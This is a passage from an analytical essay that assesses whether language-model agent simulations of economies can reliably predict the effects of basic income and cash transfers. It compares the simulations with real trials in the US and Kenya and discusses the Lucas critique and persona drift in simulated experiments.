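*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) studied the health of the same participants. The payments greatly reduced stress and psychological distress in the first year, but by the second year there was no significant difference in mental health between the groups. The results pooled over time rule out an improvement of more than 0.028 standard deviations, which is tiny. The first year overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may partly explain the early relief.

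### How strong is the match?

The table compares the trial with what Piao and colleagues report for AgentSociety.

| Outcome | OpenResearch trial | AgentSociety |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Rose, with little saved | Rose |
| Depression or distress | Fell in year one, no difference by year two | Fell |
| Employment | Fell by 4.1 percentage points | Not compared |
| Working time | Fell by about 1.3 hours a week | Not compared |
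| Recipient's other income | Fell by about $1,800 a year | Not compared |

Piao and colleagues compared the direction of the effects but not their size. In the second paper, they argue that human behaviour is too random for social experiments to reproduce one another's numbers, so simulations should be judged by whether they reach similar conclusions. That is a reasonable argument against requiring an exact match, but researchers can still check whether a simulated effect falls within the range of uncertainty that a trial reports. The team did compare sizes in another experiment, on travel during a hurricane, and found an average error of 12.73%.

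The rise in spending is weak evidence because the prompt makes it almost inevitable. Each agent has to state what share of its combined savings and income it wants to spend. If an agent always answers 10%, then, ignoring interest and price changes, the first $1,000 payment raises its spending that month by $100. The remaining $900 goes into savings, so in the second month the agent spends $190 more than it would have without the payments. By the 24th month, the difference is $920. To keep the payments from raising its spending, the agent would have had to lower its answer every month.

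Still, a simulation can get the direction of a spending change wrong. After the Chinese tax cut, one model's households received more money but spent less. Real trials don't always agree on the direction either. Vivalt and colleagues note that consumption fell moderately in the Compton Pledge, which paid an average of $450 a month for two years. If Piao and colleagues had compared their simulation with that trial, their result would have counted against it.

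The simulated fall in depression is more interesting because it doesn't follow from arithmetic, but it matches only the trial's first year. Two simulated years should be long enough for the effect to fade, and neither AgentSociety paper mentions that it did. OpenResearch had published *Does Income Affect Health?* in July 2024, but Piao and colleagues relied on the trial's spending paper.

Qwen-Plus may have been trained on text about the trial. The team checked for data leakage only in the hurricane experiment, where the model could not give the real fall in visits when asked. A model that had memorized the health results in detail should have simulated a temporary fall in distress, so the lasting improvement looks more like the common expectation that money makes people less distressed. The experts whom Miller and colleagues surveyed also overestimated the trial's effect on recipients' general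 health, use of medical care and exercise. A language model trained on what people wrote before the results came out probably reflects some of the same optimism.

Neither paper explains how the simulated government paid for the basic income, which cost $100,000 a month for 100 agents. The prompt refers to tax revenue, but the researchers don't describe any tax rise. In the trial, donors provided the money, and recipients owed no tax on it. If the agents didn't fund their payments either, the experiment resembles the trial but can't show what happens when taxpayers fund a basic income. If taxes did rise, some agents may have lost more than they gained, and the trial is the wrong comparison.

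The biggest gap is that the simulation's effect on work isn't compared with the trial's. Each month, the agents chose how willing they were to work, so the simulation must have produced the data for this comparison. The effect on employment is the trial's main finding, and it changes the cost of a basic income because people who earn less pay less tax.

A simulated drop in work would also need careful interpretation, because AgentSociety has no model of unemployment or of bargaining between workers and firms. Its agents can therefore adjust their work more freely than most of the people they represent. In the trial, most of the drop in work came from people not having a job rather than working shorter hours. Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours, and when the trial began, 44% of employed participants wanted to work more or less than they did.

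Piao and colleagues also interviewed the agents, and wrote that their opinions reflected common views of basic income. Some of the opinions came from oddities in the simulated economy. Several agents complained that negative interest rates were reducing their savings. Ordinary American savers have not had this problem, so the agents had a reason to spend that the trial's participants did not have. One agent, who earned $3.90 an hour, far below the federal minimum of $7.25, valued the payments for the stability they gave. Interviews like these are a good way to find faults in a simulation.

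### A cash grant in a simulated Nepali town

Regmi and colleagues made it much easier to see where the money went. Their simulated Lakeside has 762 businesses, and its 100 agents act hour by hour. The program records every transaction. In each of the 41,328 hours recorded across 91 runs, the total amount of money matched the sum of the agents' balances.

One day into a two-week run, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 Nepali rupees from a government account, a large gift given that the median agent had about 24,000. The other 80 agents, who lived in the same town and shared its shops and tourists, were the comparison group. Regmi and colleagues repeated the experiment nine times.

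The recipients spent little of the grant. They still held 99.8% of it after 60 hours and 96.7% after 311 hours. Purchase records show that they spent an average of 2,096 rupees after the grant, compared with 1,896 for the other agents, a difference equal to 4% of the grant. By either method, the marginal propensity to consume was 3% to 4%, which Regmi and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. They contrast this with 20% to 50% for real households and call their agents savers.

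### Thirteen days against three months

That contrast is less striking given the periods involved. The simulation followed the grant for 311 hours, or about 13 days. Regmi and colleagues don't give a period for the human range, but one of the two studies they cite for it measured spending from the 2001 American tax rebates over three months.

If people spent 20% to 50% of a windfall evenly over three months, they would have spent about 3% to 7% of it after 13 days. The agents spent 3% to 4%, which is within that range.

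Real spending is probably faster than this at the start. In the French experiment by Boehm and colleagues, people spent 23% of the money on an ordinary prepaid card within a month, which at an even pace would be about 10% after 13 days. The agents spent 4%, less than half as much. That gap is still sizeable, but much smaller than the one between 4% and 50%. A prepaid card in France and a cash grant in Nepal are also too different to expect identical figures.

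The simulated estimate is also uncertain. The test of extra spending across the nine runs gave a p-value of 0.22, which implies a 95% range of roughly −3% to 11% of the grant. The result is therefore consistent with agents spending as quickly as the French recipients did. It rules out agents spending half of a windfall within two weeks, but the three-month figures don't suggest that people would spend that fast.

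The agents may also have had too little to buy. Regmi and colleagues list economic actions such as buying food, setting prices, starting a shift and paying another agent. A person who unexpectedly receives cash worth a fifth of their wealth might repair a roof, replace a phone or pay an overdue bill, but is unlikely to eat much more. With few ways to spend money in a simulation, almost any agent would appear inclined to save.

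This simulation and AgentSociety used different models from the same family, Qwen, but their agents handled money in nearly opposite ways. Much of the difference may come from how each simulation presents the decision. An agent that chooses what share of all its money to spend will spend part of any grant unless it changes that share, while an agent that decides on one purchase at a time will save the grant unless it finds something extra to buy. People make both kinds of decision, so neither format is obviously wrong, but a researcher who tried only one could easily mistake the format's effect for a fact about households.

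Giving the same agents the same grant in both formats could settle the matter. If their spending differed greatly between the two, the format would explain more of the result than the model's knowledge of people. A plain survey question can also mislead, as the exaggerated spending predictions in *HouseholdBench* showed.

### More tourists but no more wages

Regmi and colleagues also tested whether money reached workers through their employers. They raised the number of tourists arriving each hour from 0.5 to 6 and compared the results.

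| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Total wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Revenue rose 4.62-fold because 1.50 times as many businesses traded and the average business took in 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners hardly changed prices either, repricing about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale whether the town was busy or quiet.

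Some of this is normal for a two-week period. Few real restaurants would raise their menu prices or hourly pay that soon after a tourist boom began. But they would have staff work longer or hire more people, which would raise their total wage bill. The flat wage total is therefore less realistic than the flat prices.

Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes prices sticky. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times among roughly 28,000 actions in a run, and the experiment can't show whether this was due to the design of the menus or the agents' lack of interest in changing prices. They suggest, but didn't run, a simple test that reminds owners they can raise wages when a shift sells out. If wages then followed revenue, the problem would lie in the prompt.

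A transfer can help people who never receive it if recipients spend the money and businesses then pay more in wages. Both steps were weak or absent in this simulated town, so a transfer there would help few people besides its recipients, even if a real one helped many.

### Changing the model, the memory and the length of the run

To find out what drove these results, Regmi and colleagues changed one feature at a time and compared runs that shared the same random starting conditions. The largest changes came from replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The Gini coefficient of wealth rose by 5.8%, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and 62.4% more agents moved between fifths of the wealth distribution. For each outcome, all nine pairs of runs changed in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine pairs.

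Part of the difference may reflect how well each model operates the software. With gpt-oss-20b, economic actions failed about twice as often, and an agent whose purchases often fail will look thrifty even when it is trying to spend. The researchers had to change several settings before gpt-oss-20b ran properly, and a third model, from Mistral, could not get past the first few simulated hours. They tested the cash grant only with Qwen, so the 3% to 4% figure may not hold for other models.

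The null result for memory is less certain. Median wealth fell by 4.1% when agents lost their memory tools. This could be chance, but Regmi and colleagues had only six pairs of runs for this test, and they stress that failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none. Memory may also matter more in a longer experiment with repeated payments. People who expect payments to continue can plan around them, but these agents received a single grant, so they had no pattern of payments to remember.

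The agents were also poor at learning from failure. About 95% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the program limits the number of conversations. In one run, agents received 3,894 messages saying they were already in too many conversations, but they kept sending invitations. The researchers chose that limit, so the failures aren't evidence about the agents' social skills. It is more worrying that the agents didn't adjust, because people usually respond to a new tax or benefit by finding out what works and changing their habits.

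Finally, Regmi and colleagues ran the town for longer without a grant to see whether rich agents stayed rich. The rank correlation in the table compares agents' wealth at the start and end of a run.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation | Agents who changed wealth fifth | Gini coefficient at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
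| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

After two weeks, very few agents have moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, but by week 12 nearly half have. If wealth were reshuffled at random, about 80% would move. Rankings would shift over time in most economies as gains and losses add up, so the slow pace is the more useful finding. In the longest simulation, inequality took about ten weeks to settle, and a researcher who stopped after two would have missed nearly all of the change.

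The 26-week result comes from a single run, which Regmi and colleagues list among their limitations. The difference between 2 and 12 weeks is better supported, because every 12-week run showed more movement than every 2-week run. The agents had only two weeks to spend the cash grant. Repeating the grant test over 12 weeks with both models would show whether the agents are savers or just slow to spend. It would also cover about the same period as the American rebate study.

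## Can a simulation show economy-wide effects that a pilot misses?

Simulating a longer cash trial in one town would still leave out the people who would pay for a national program. Donors funded the OpenResearch trial, and it was far too small to change wages or rents in Dallas or Chicago. A national basic income would reach everyone, and the government would have to tax, borrow or cut other spending to fund it. The best argument for simulation is that a researcher can pay every simulated household, tax people to fund the payments, and let prices and wages adjust.

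### Who pays

The three households from the first section show how much the source of the money matters. Suppose each receives 12,000, funded either by a donor or by a 20% tax on all three households' incomes, and nobody changes how much they earn.

| | Before | Donor pays | 20% tax pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest household | 20,000 | 32,000 | 28,000 |
| Middle household | 40,000 | 52,000 | 44,000 |
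| Top household | 120,000 | 132,000 | 108,000 |
| Kept from the next 100 earned | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Every household gains 12,000 if a donor funds the payments, but if a tax funds them, the middle household gains only 4,000 and the top one loses 12,000. The payments may lead people to work less in both cases, but the tax also gives them less reason to work because they keep less of what they earn. A pilot that uses outside money measures only the effect of the payments.

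The payment also raises spending by less when taxes fund it than when a donor does. If the poorest household spends 90% of any gain, the middle one 60% and the top one 30%, and each cuts spending by the same share of any loss, the donor's money raises total spending by 21,600 and the tax-funded payment raises it by 6,000. A government could borrow instead, but households that expect higher taxes later may save some of the payment to cover them.

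### Prices, jobs and people who move

Extra spending raises output where firms have spare capacity and raises prices where they don't. Higher prices help sellers and hurt buyers. A 3% price rise would take away about a tenth of the poorest household's 8,000 gain, and a poor household that didn't qualify for the payment would be worse off. Rents are a particular worry because cities can't build homes quickly. If every tenant has more to spend on the same number of flats, landlords can collect part of the transfer. In a small pilot, recipients compete for flats with people who received nothing, so rents stay where they were.

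Wages could rise or fall, depending on the policy. If a basic income leads many people to leave low-paid jobs, employers may have to raise pay, which helps the remaining workers at the expense of owners and customers. If a top-up is paid only to people in work, more people look for jobs and employers can fill them at lower pay, so workers who don't qualify for the top-up earn less.

A national policy may also change the jobs on offer. Many participants in the OpenResearch trial wanted different hours, but an employer is unlikely to redesign its shifts for one grant recipient. It might do so if half the staff asked, so people could cut their hours more under a national policy than in the trial. On the other hand, when one recipient turns down a job, another applicant may take it. The trial then shows a fall in employment among recipients, even though total employment in the city is unchanged.

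Researchers also choose a pilot's participants in advance, so nobody can qualify by moving to the area. A permanent regional scheme might attract newcomers, who would gain from the payment but raise its cost and local rents. High earners might leave to escape the tax, and those who stayed would have to pay more or receive less. People who can take their pay in an untaxed form similarly gain by avoiding the tax, while ordinary employees make up the lost revenue.

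A simulation can include all of these channels, but only if its designers build them in. Households in TaxAI could not hide income, and wages in simulated Lakeside hardly moved when business revenue more than quadrupled.

### The Kenya experiment

The main real-world benchmark is *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022), a study of a programme run by the charity GiveDirectly in rural western Kenya. Between 2014 and 2017, more than 10,500 poor households received about $1,000 each, in three payments over eight months. Households qualified if their home had a thatched roof, and about a third of households did. In the peak year, the transfers equalled about 16% of the treated areas' GDP.

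The researchers grouped the 653 villages into 68 local clusters and randomly assigned 33 clusters to high intensity and 35 to low. They then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in each high-intensity cluster and one-third in each low-intensity cluster to receive the cash. This let them compare people who lived near many treated villages with people who lived near few, whether or not their own village received cash.

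Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending about 13% more than they otherwise would have ($335 a year, in dollars adjusted for local prices). Recipients' spending rose by about the same amount. The non-recipients paid for their extra spending with higher earnings, mostly wages, and not by borrowing, drawing down savings or receiving gifts from neighbours.

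Local businesses' revenue rose by 65% in treated villages and by 48% in untreated ones. A simple comparison between the two kinds of village showed no significant difference, with a slightly negative estimate. Researchers running an ordinary village-level trial would have concluded that the cash did nothing for local business. This is strong evidence that a pilot can miss a large effect even when it is properly randomised.

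Consumer prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% in the months with the largest transfers. Hourly wages for non-recipients rose by about a quarter, though that estimate is only marginally significant. Land prices rose by an estimated 9% to 14%, but this could be due to chance, and migration did not change. Inequality within treated villages did not fall significantly because better-off neighbours also gained, whereas a microsimulation of the same payments would have predicted a fall.

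Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers raised local output by $2.50 over 29 months, a multiplier of 2.5. The standard error is about 1.4, so the 95% range runs from just below 0 to a little over 5. An earlier simulation of cash transfers in rural Kenya forecast a multiplier of 1.6 to 1.9. The experiment is consistent with that forecast, but the range is so wide that almost any other reasonable forecast would also have fit.

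### Would a rich country see the same effects?

Recipients of cash transfers in Kenya spent about 93% of the money within 27 months, and about 76 cents of each dollar went to goods and services produced nearby. In the simplest textbook model, that 76 cents becomes a neighbour's income, the neighbour spends 76% of it locally, and so on. Each dollar of transfers then produces 0.76/(1 − 0.76), or about 3.2 dollars, of local output. If only 40 cents were spent locally each time, the total would be 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7 dollars. Households in rich countries usually save more of a windfall and buy more from far away, so a transfer there should add less to local output.

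Kenyan firms could also meet the extra demand without raising prices. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and a miller who spends most of the day waiting can grind more grain with the same machine. *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports that businesses in the United States use their capacity over 20% more intensively than those in Nigeria or Sierra Leone. A large transfer in a busy American city would probably push up prices more than one in Kenya.

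The experiment can't measure how raising the money would affect the economy, since donors outside the area provided it. The payments totaled less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, so the central bank had no reason to raise interest rates. Households in untreated villages paid only about $17 a year in tax, so they had little tax to avoid. Recipients also knew that the payments were one-off.

### What established models add

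Economists have several ways to estimate the effects that a pilot leaves out.

| Tool | Taken from data | Assumed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsimulation alone | Household incomes, tax and benefit rules | Nobody changes their behaviour | Who pays and who receives |
| Microsimulation with elasticities | The same, plus measured responses | Old responses apply to the new policy, and wages and prices stay fixed | Changes in work and taxable income |
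| Macroeconomic model with unequal households | Wealth, income risk, spending from windfalls | Most households plan ahead, and markets balance | Changes in wages, prices and saving |
| Rule-based agent-based model | Broad patterns in output, employment and firms | Written rules for hiring, pricing and spending | Unemployment, bankruptcies and crises |

Microsimulation is best suited to questions about financing. Analysts can use it to calculate the tax rate needed to pay for a transfer and to identify which kinds of household would be worse off. To predict a rise in rents or wages, they need a model in which rents and wages can change.

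Walker and colleagues built a simulation of the Kenyan villages in which firms can't hire half a worker and so often have idle time. Before estimating the model, they publicly registered its structure and the predictions they would check. The model produced a multiplier of 1.5 and inflation of 1.3%. The multiplier is well within the experiment's wide range, but the inflation figure looks too high, since the experiment's estimated price rises peaked below about 1%. The experiment's results were already public, so this was not a true forecast, though registration made it harder to adjust the model until it fitted them. In the model, a simple comparison of treated and untreated households understates the programme's benefits by about 40%, and multipliers are smaller in cities.

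GiveDirectly is running another large trial in Malawi, giving about $550 to every adult in the treated villages. Kim and VanVuren (2026) published a forecast for the trial in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers* before any outcome data existed. They expect a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.5, probably closer to 1.5.

The multiplier depends on how easily people can change jobs. In the model, households see more customers with money and rush from farming into trade, where hours rise by 13% in the first month. Farm output falls, but total trade doesn't grow because the traders mostly compete for the same customers. If people can't switch jobs, the multiplier is 1.5 instead of 1.1. In a version of the model for Kenya, the same restriction raises it from 1.6 to 2.5. A trial in a few villages might not reveal that job switching matters, which is a good reason to have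 the model, but running the model can't establish which assumption is right.

Rule-based models do not assume that households plan ahead. Giovanni Dosi and co-authors have developed the best-known family of these models for studying growth, recessions and inequality. In them, firms invent machines, borrow, hire and go bankrupt according to written rules, and workers spend what they earn. In a 2013 version, economies in which profits took a larger share of income had deeper recessions and higher unemployment, and taxes and unemployment benefits did more to stabilise them. Models like this can generate a crisis without an outside shock, which many equilibrium models cannot. But if workers spend all their income and never choose to work less, moving money from profits to workers will tend to look beneficial, because the model includes the effect redistribution could have on demand but omits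 any harm it might do by discouraging work.

### The Lucas critique

All of these models have to predict behaviour under a policy that doesn't exist yet. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that behaviour measured under one policy may not continue under another.

Suppose a government sends households a one-off rebate every few years, and economists find over decades that people consistently spend 30% of each rebate within three months. The government then plans a permanent monthly payment, and a simulation assumes people will spend 30% of that too. But people had saved most of each rebate because they didn't know when the next would come. Once money arrives every month, they have less reason to save it and may spend 80% or 90%. The forecast is wrong even though the economists measured correctly, because the 30% was a response to one-off rebates and not a fixed trait of households.

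*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) adds that, besides affecting saving, a policy can change how workers choose their effort and how firms invest.

The problem is less serious for small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites Leeper and Zha's argument that people would take a long time to notice a modest policy change, and so would carry on as before. According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), the distinction depends on whether people see a change as a disturbance within the existing system or as a new system. They might see a one-point rise in a tax rate as a disturbance, but they would see a basic income as a new system, because politicians would debate it for years and every household would receive it.

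Economists responded to Lucas by modelling what households want and can afford, then recalculating their best choices under each policy. Macroeconomic models with unequal households use this approach, as do simulations with trained agents. It only works if the goals are right and don't change with the policy. Kim and VanVuren also had to include some households that spend everything they have in each period, because without them the model severely underpredicted the effects of real cash transfers. Those households make the model more realistic, but they follow a fixed rule of the kind Lucas warned about. Some of them might start saving if the payments became large and permanent.

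### Can language-model agents reason their way out?

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) argues that language-model agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a new situation instead of following a programmed rule, though it doesn't claim that they escape the critique completely.

One experiment tested a minimum wage by having 43 language models play an employer choosing between two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none. In some runs, a minimum wage of $15 an hour raised any lower wage request to that level. The simulated employers then chose the experienced applicant more often. Real employers had also shifted towards more productive workers in an earlier field experiment by Horton. Nobody programmed the simulated response, which counts in the method's favour.

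The size of the response was less stable. The minimum wage raised the average experience of the person hired by about one month, or by about three months if the prompt also mentioned that the typical wage was $12. The employers had to hire somebody, so the experiment couldn't show whether a minimum wage destroys jobs across the economy.

The main objection is that the models learned their responses from text that people wrote under existing policies. A defender can reply that this text covers many countries' tax and benefit systems, and people's reactions when those systems changed. It is therefore far more varied than an economist's data from one country. That should help with a policy that resembles one already tried somewhere, but much less with a national basic income that people could live on.

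Horton and colleagues discuss a language model that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides in New York. It became good at predicting routes between new pairs of junctions, but the street map implied by its answers left out real streets and included invented ones, and its predictions became far less accurate when the researchers added detours. A new tax is much like a detour because it changes the conditions the model learned from. Horton and colleagues respond that clear instructions make the task easier, and that it is unclear how far the most capable general models share this weakness. But if the instructions tell an agent how to weigh money against leisure, the results again depend heavily on the researcher's own theory. Horton and colleagues also accept that no statistical method can guarantee accuracy in a new setting without a correct model of causes.

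To answer Lucas, simulated behaviour has to respond to a policy change as real behaviour would. Language-model agents can clearly change their behaviour, but their ability to reason doesn't ensure that they change it realistically, since real people overlook tax changes, misunderstand them or take years to react. Some agents don't even adjust sensibly, as Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game showed. Agents also need to know what has changed. EconAgent's households see their latest tax bill and rebate, but a household that doesn't know whether a payment is permanent can't plan around it.

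### What the 2026 platforms have to show

The simulation in *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), which its builders call a digital twin of socio-economic systems, can't yet show what a tax does to jobs because it has no labour or financial market. They tested a 40% discount on pizza with 30 simulated households, one restaurant and one shop over nine days. As online posts about pizza increased, sales first rose and then levelled off or fell, partly because crowds put people off. This pattern appeared with all four language models, and real shopping streets show a similar one. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only a small part of social life.

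*From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), by an overlapping team, includes a basic income in a simulation of 20 households designed to study how opinions form. But the researchers chose how strongly prices react (0.2) and how strongly wages react (0.03). If the basic income caused little wage growth in the simulation, the chosen wage value would be the first explanation to check.

Other builders make broader claims. *AgentEconomist* (2026) describes a system that can simulate "plausible responses to novel policy shocks", such as basic income. Plausible responses can suggest what to study, but a plausible forecast can still be wrong. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) scores its 100 agents on whether the simulated economy's ups and downs resemble those in real output and price data. A model could do well on that test and still wrongly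 predict the response to a tax.

Real data are becoming more common in these simulators. *EconGym* (2025) lists the AI Economist, EconAgent and AgentSociety as platforms that nobody had fitted to real data. *EconGym* is fitted to real data, and it provides the economy in *Economic World Model*, which comes closest to a serious economy-wide test. The researchers made one-year forecasts by restarting the model each year and refitting it to the latest data. Their forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. A longer forecast from 2014, using settings fitted to 2015 to 2019, missed the 2020 recession. The model did reproduce the fall in output and consumption once the researchers supplied the drop in working hours.

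Neither result tests a policy, so the researchers also simulated an increase in government borrowing. They compared the effects with those in an established life-cycle model, because nobody can observe what the same economy would have done without the borrowing. Both models showed some of the same short-run effects, including higher consumption and lower investment. This is reassuring if the older model is right, but both could be wrong in the same way.

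None of these tests compares a simulation with a real tax reform or a large transfer programme. The Kenya experiment would allow such a comparison, although a language model's training data may already include its results. The Malawi trial avoids that problem if researchers register their forecasts before the results come out. They could then check whether a simulated village predicts the outcome more accurately than Kim and VanVuren's range of 1.1 to 1.5.

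## Does a realistic population give accurate policy effects?

A registered forecast for the Malawi trial would directly test whether a simulation can predict the effects of cash. Most tests of simulated people instead check for statistical realism, which is how closely simulated answers match the averages, spread and group differences of real people's answers. This check requires only a survey, not the experiment needed to check a treatment effect. Researchers who rely on realism assume that if a simulated population answers like real people, it will also react to a policy as they would.

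### Two plausible averages and a wrong effect

*Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the OpenResearch trial, participants who received $50 a month worked 30.2 hours a week on average, and those who received $1,000 a month worked 1.8 hours less. This is the raw difference between the two groups. Vivalt and colleagues' own analysis put it at about 1.3 hours. The table shows the real trial results alongside two invented simulations of the same trial.

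| | Hours with $50 | Hours with $1,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 30.2 | 28.4 | −1.8 |
| Realistic simulation | 29.0 | 29.6 | +0.6 |
| Unrealistic simulation | 40.2 | 38.4 | −1.8 |

The realistic simulation is off by 1.2 hours in each group, or about 4%. But it underestimates hours worked with the small payment and overestimates them with the large one, so it wrongly predicts that cash makes people work more. The unrealistic simulation overestimates everyone's hours by ten, but it gets the effect exactly right because the error is the same in both groups and cancels out when they are compared.

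The error in a simulated policy effect is the error in the outcome with the policy minus the error in the outcome without it. Errors cancel out when they are the same in both outcomes, but add up when they are in opposite directions. Researchers can use a survey taken before a reform to check only the outcome without the policy, so even a perfect match with the survey doesn't show that the outcome with the policy is accurate.

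### Eleven climate messages in 62 countries

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. They used data from a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant was in a control group or received one of 11 interventions, such as reading a text about the scientific consensus or writing to a future generation. Li and Ji scored three outcomes from 0 to 100: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was measured by a task that earned up to eight planted trees.

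Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received a description of each participant, including age, education, household appliances and political views. For people in a treated group, the models also received the text of the intervention. Each model then predicted the person's answers. For comparison, two simple regressions also predicted these answers.

| Average error, in points | Language models | Regressions | Ratio |
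|---|---|---|---|
| A person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 1.07 |
| The effect of an intervention | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 2.10 |

The language models were almost as accurate as the regressions in predicting the answers, but their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large.

Li and Ji then chose between prompts the way a researcher without an experiment would have to. They tested several on 5,093 people from the control group, and the one that best matched individual answers included the real answers of six similar people. Using this prompt made the effect estimates worse in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error on the action effects rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The six people came from the same experimental group as the person in the prompt, so the estimates were wrong even though the models were given real answers from some treated people.

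Another prompt made the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour. It improved the effect estimates in 8 of 9 cases, but results for individual answers were mixed, so a researcher choosing prompts for realism could easily have rejected it.

Realism also gave little help in deciding which countries' results to trust. The rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries were in both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects, when one or two would be expected by chance. Li and Ji found no consistent link in two further climate experiments with a total of 20,785 participants.

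One likely cause is that simulated people are too consistent. Among real participants, belief in climate change and willingness to do the tree-planting task correlated at just 0.11, because plenty of people who worry about the climate don't do the work. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the values-based reasoning prompt, even though the researchers asked about each outcome separately. A tax simulation could have the same problem. Simulated workers who resent a tax may also work less, while many real workers complain about it but keep working as much as before.

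This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the tightest link also gave the most accurate effects. When Li and Ji told the model to judge attitudes and behaviour independently, its errors on action grew for all three interventions they tested. When they rewrote the messages to argue against climate action, simulated attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but simulated actions showed no consistent pattern.

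### What the regressions had already seen

The ratio of 2.10 is weaker evidence against the simulation than it seems. Li and Ji trained a separate regression for each experimental group on the real answers of 80% of its members, so subtracting one group's predictions from another's more or less reproduces the experiment's own result. No government has answers from treated people before it tries a policy. A fairer baseline would be a forecast made without the results, such as a forecast of no effect.

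The measured effects are also noisy. The 59,508 people were divided among 12 groups in each of 62 countries, which leaves about 80 people per group. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of almost 5 points, so much of the regressions' error may be noise in the experiment. The language models' error of about 9 points is harder to attribute to noise. The finding about prompts is stronger evidence, because it comes from comparing the models with themselves and doesn't involve the regressions.

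All three models were small and cheap when they came out, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Li and Ji accept that larger or specially trained models might do better. Their subject also differs from taxes, because a climate message tries to persuade people without changing their budget, while a tax changes what an hour of work pays. A language model might find responses to a tax easier to predict, since it can use arithmetic as a partial guide. But those responses also depend on things outside the tax rule, such as whether an employer lets people change their hours. Tree planting is the closest of the three outcomes to a decision about work, because it took participants some effort, and the models made their largest errors on it.

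A simulation can also fail a test of realism and still be useful for predicting the direction of an effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested language models in nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models mostly reproduced the direction of the human results, including a tendency to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, but the spread of their answers was often quite different from the human spread.

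### When the policy changes the person

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) presents observing the same simulated person with and without a treatment as one of the main benefits of using language models. A researcher can give the model the same persona twice, but a persona of a few lines leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills the gaps using the whole prompt, including the part about the policy.

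Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, described 40 grocery products to GPT-4o-mini at prices from zero to twice the normal level, and asked it to fill in details that the current price should not affect. When they raised the price, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product.

This is a reasonable description of shops, since an expensive carton of juice is probably in an expensive shop, where other brands cost more too. But the researchers wanted to know what happens when one price rises and everything else stays the same. They asked about 1,000 Americans about the same products, and people's willingness to buy fell as prices rose. The simulated customers' willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

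Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call the problem user drift and describe it mathematically. In a simplified form, the average outcome in a simulated group is:

average = sum over all types of person of (share of that type × outcome for that type under the policy)

Random assignment in a real experiment gives both groups the same mix of people, apart from chance. In a simulation, the mix can depend on the policy, because the policy is already in the prompt when the language model generates what the person is like. The difference in results between the groups then combines the effect of the policy with the effect of having different people in each group. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a simulated experiment as an observational study, in which people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't.

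Lin and colleagues test for drift by asking about things the treatment could not have changed, such as a simulated person's race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two groups, the groups contain different simulated people. They found substantial differences in most of the models they tried, both in opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films. Their questions about race are a better test than those about ideology, because a political statement might change the ideology a real person reports but can't change their race.

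### A cash transfer in a prompt

Suppose the persona is a 34-year-old renter, and the policy pays $1,000 a month. Half of such renters have steady jobs and work 38 hours a week, and the other half have insecure jobs and work 20. The payment makes everyone work one hour less a week, so the true effect is −1 hour.

| What the prompt mentions | Share imagined with steady jobs | Average hours | Apparent effect |
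|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 50% | 29.0 | |
| A payment, with no drift | 50% | 28.0 | −1.0 |
| $1,000 a month in government assistance | 30% | 24.4 | −4.6 |
| $1,000 a month as a tax rebate | 70% | 31.6 | +2.6 |

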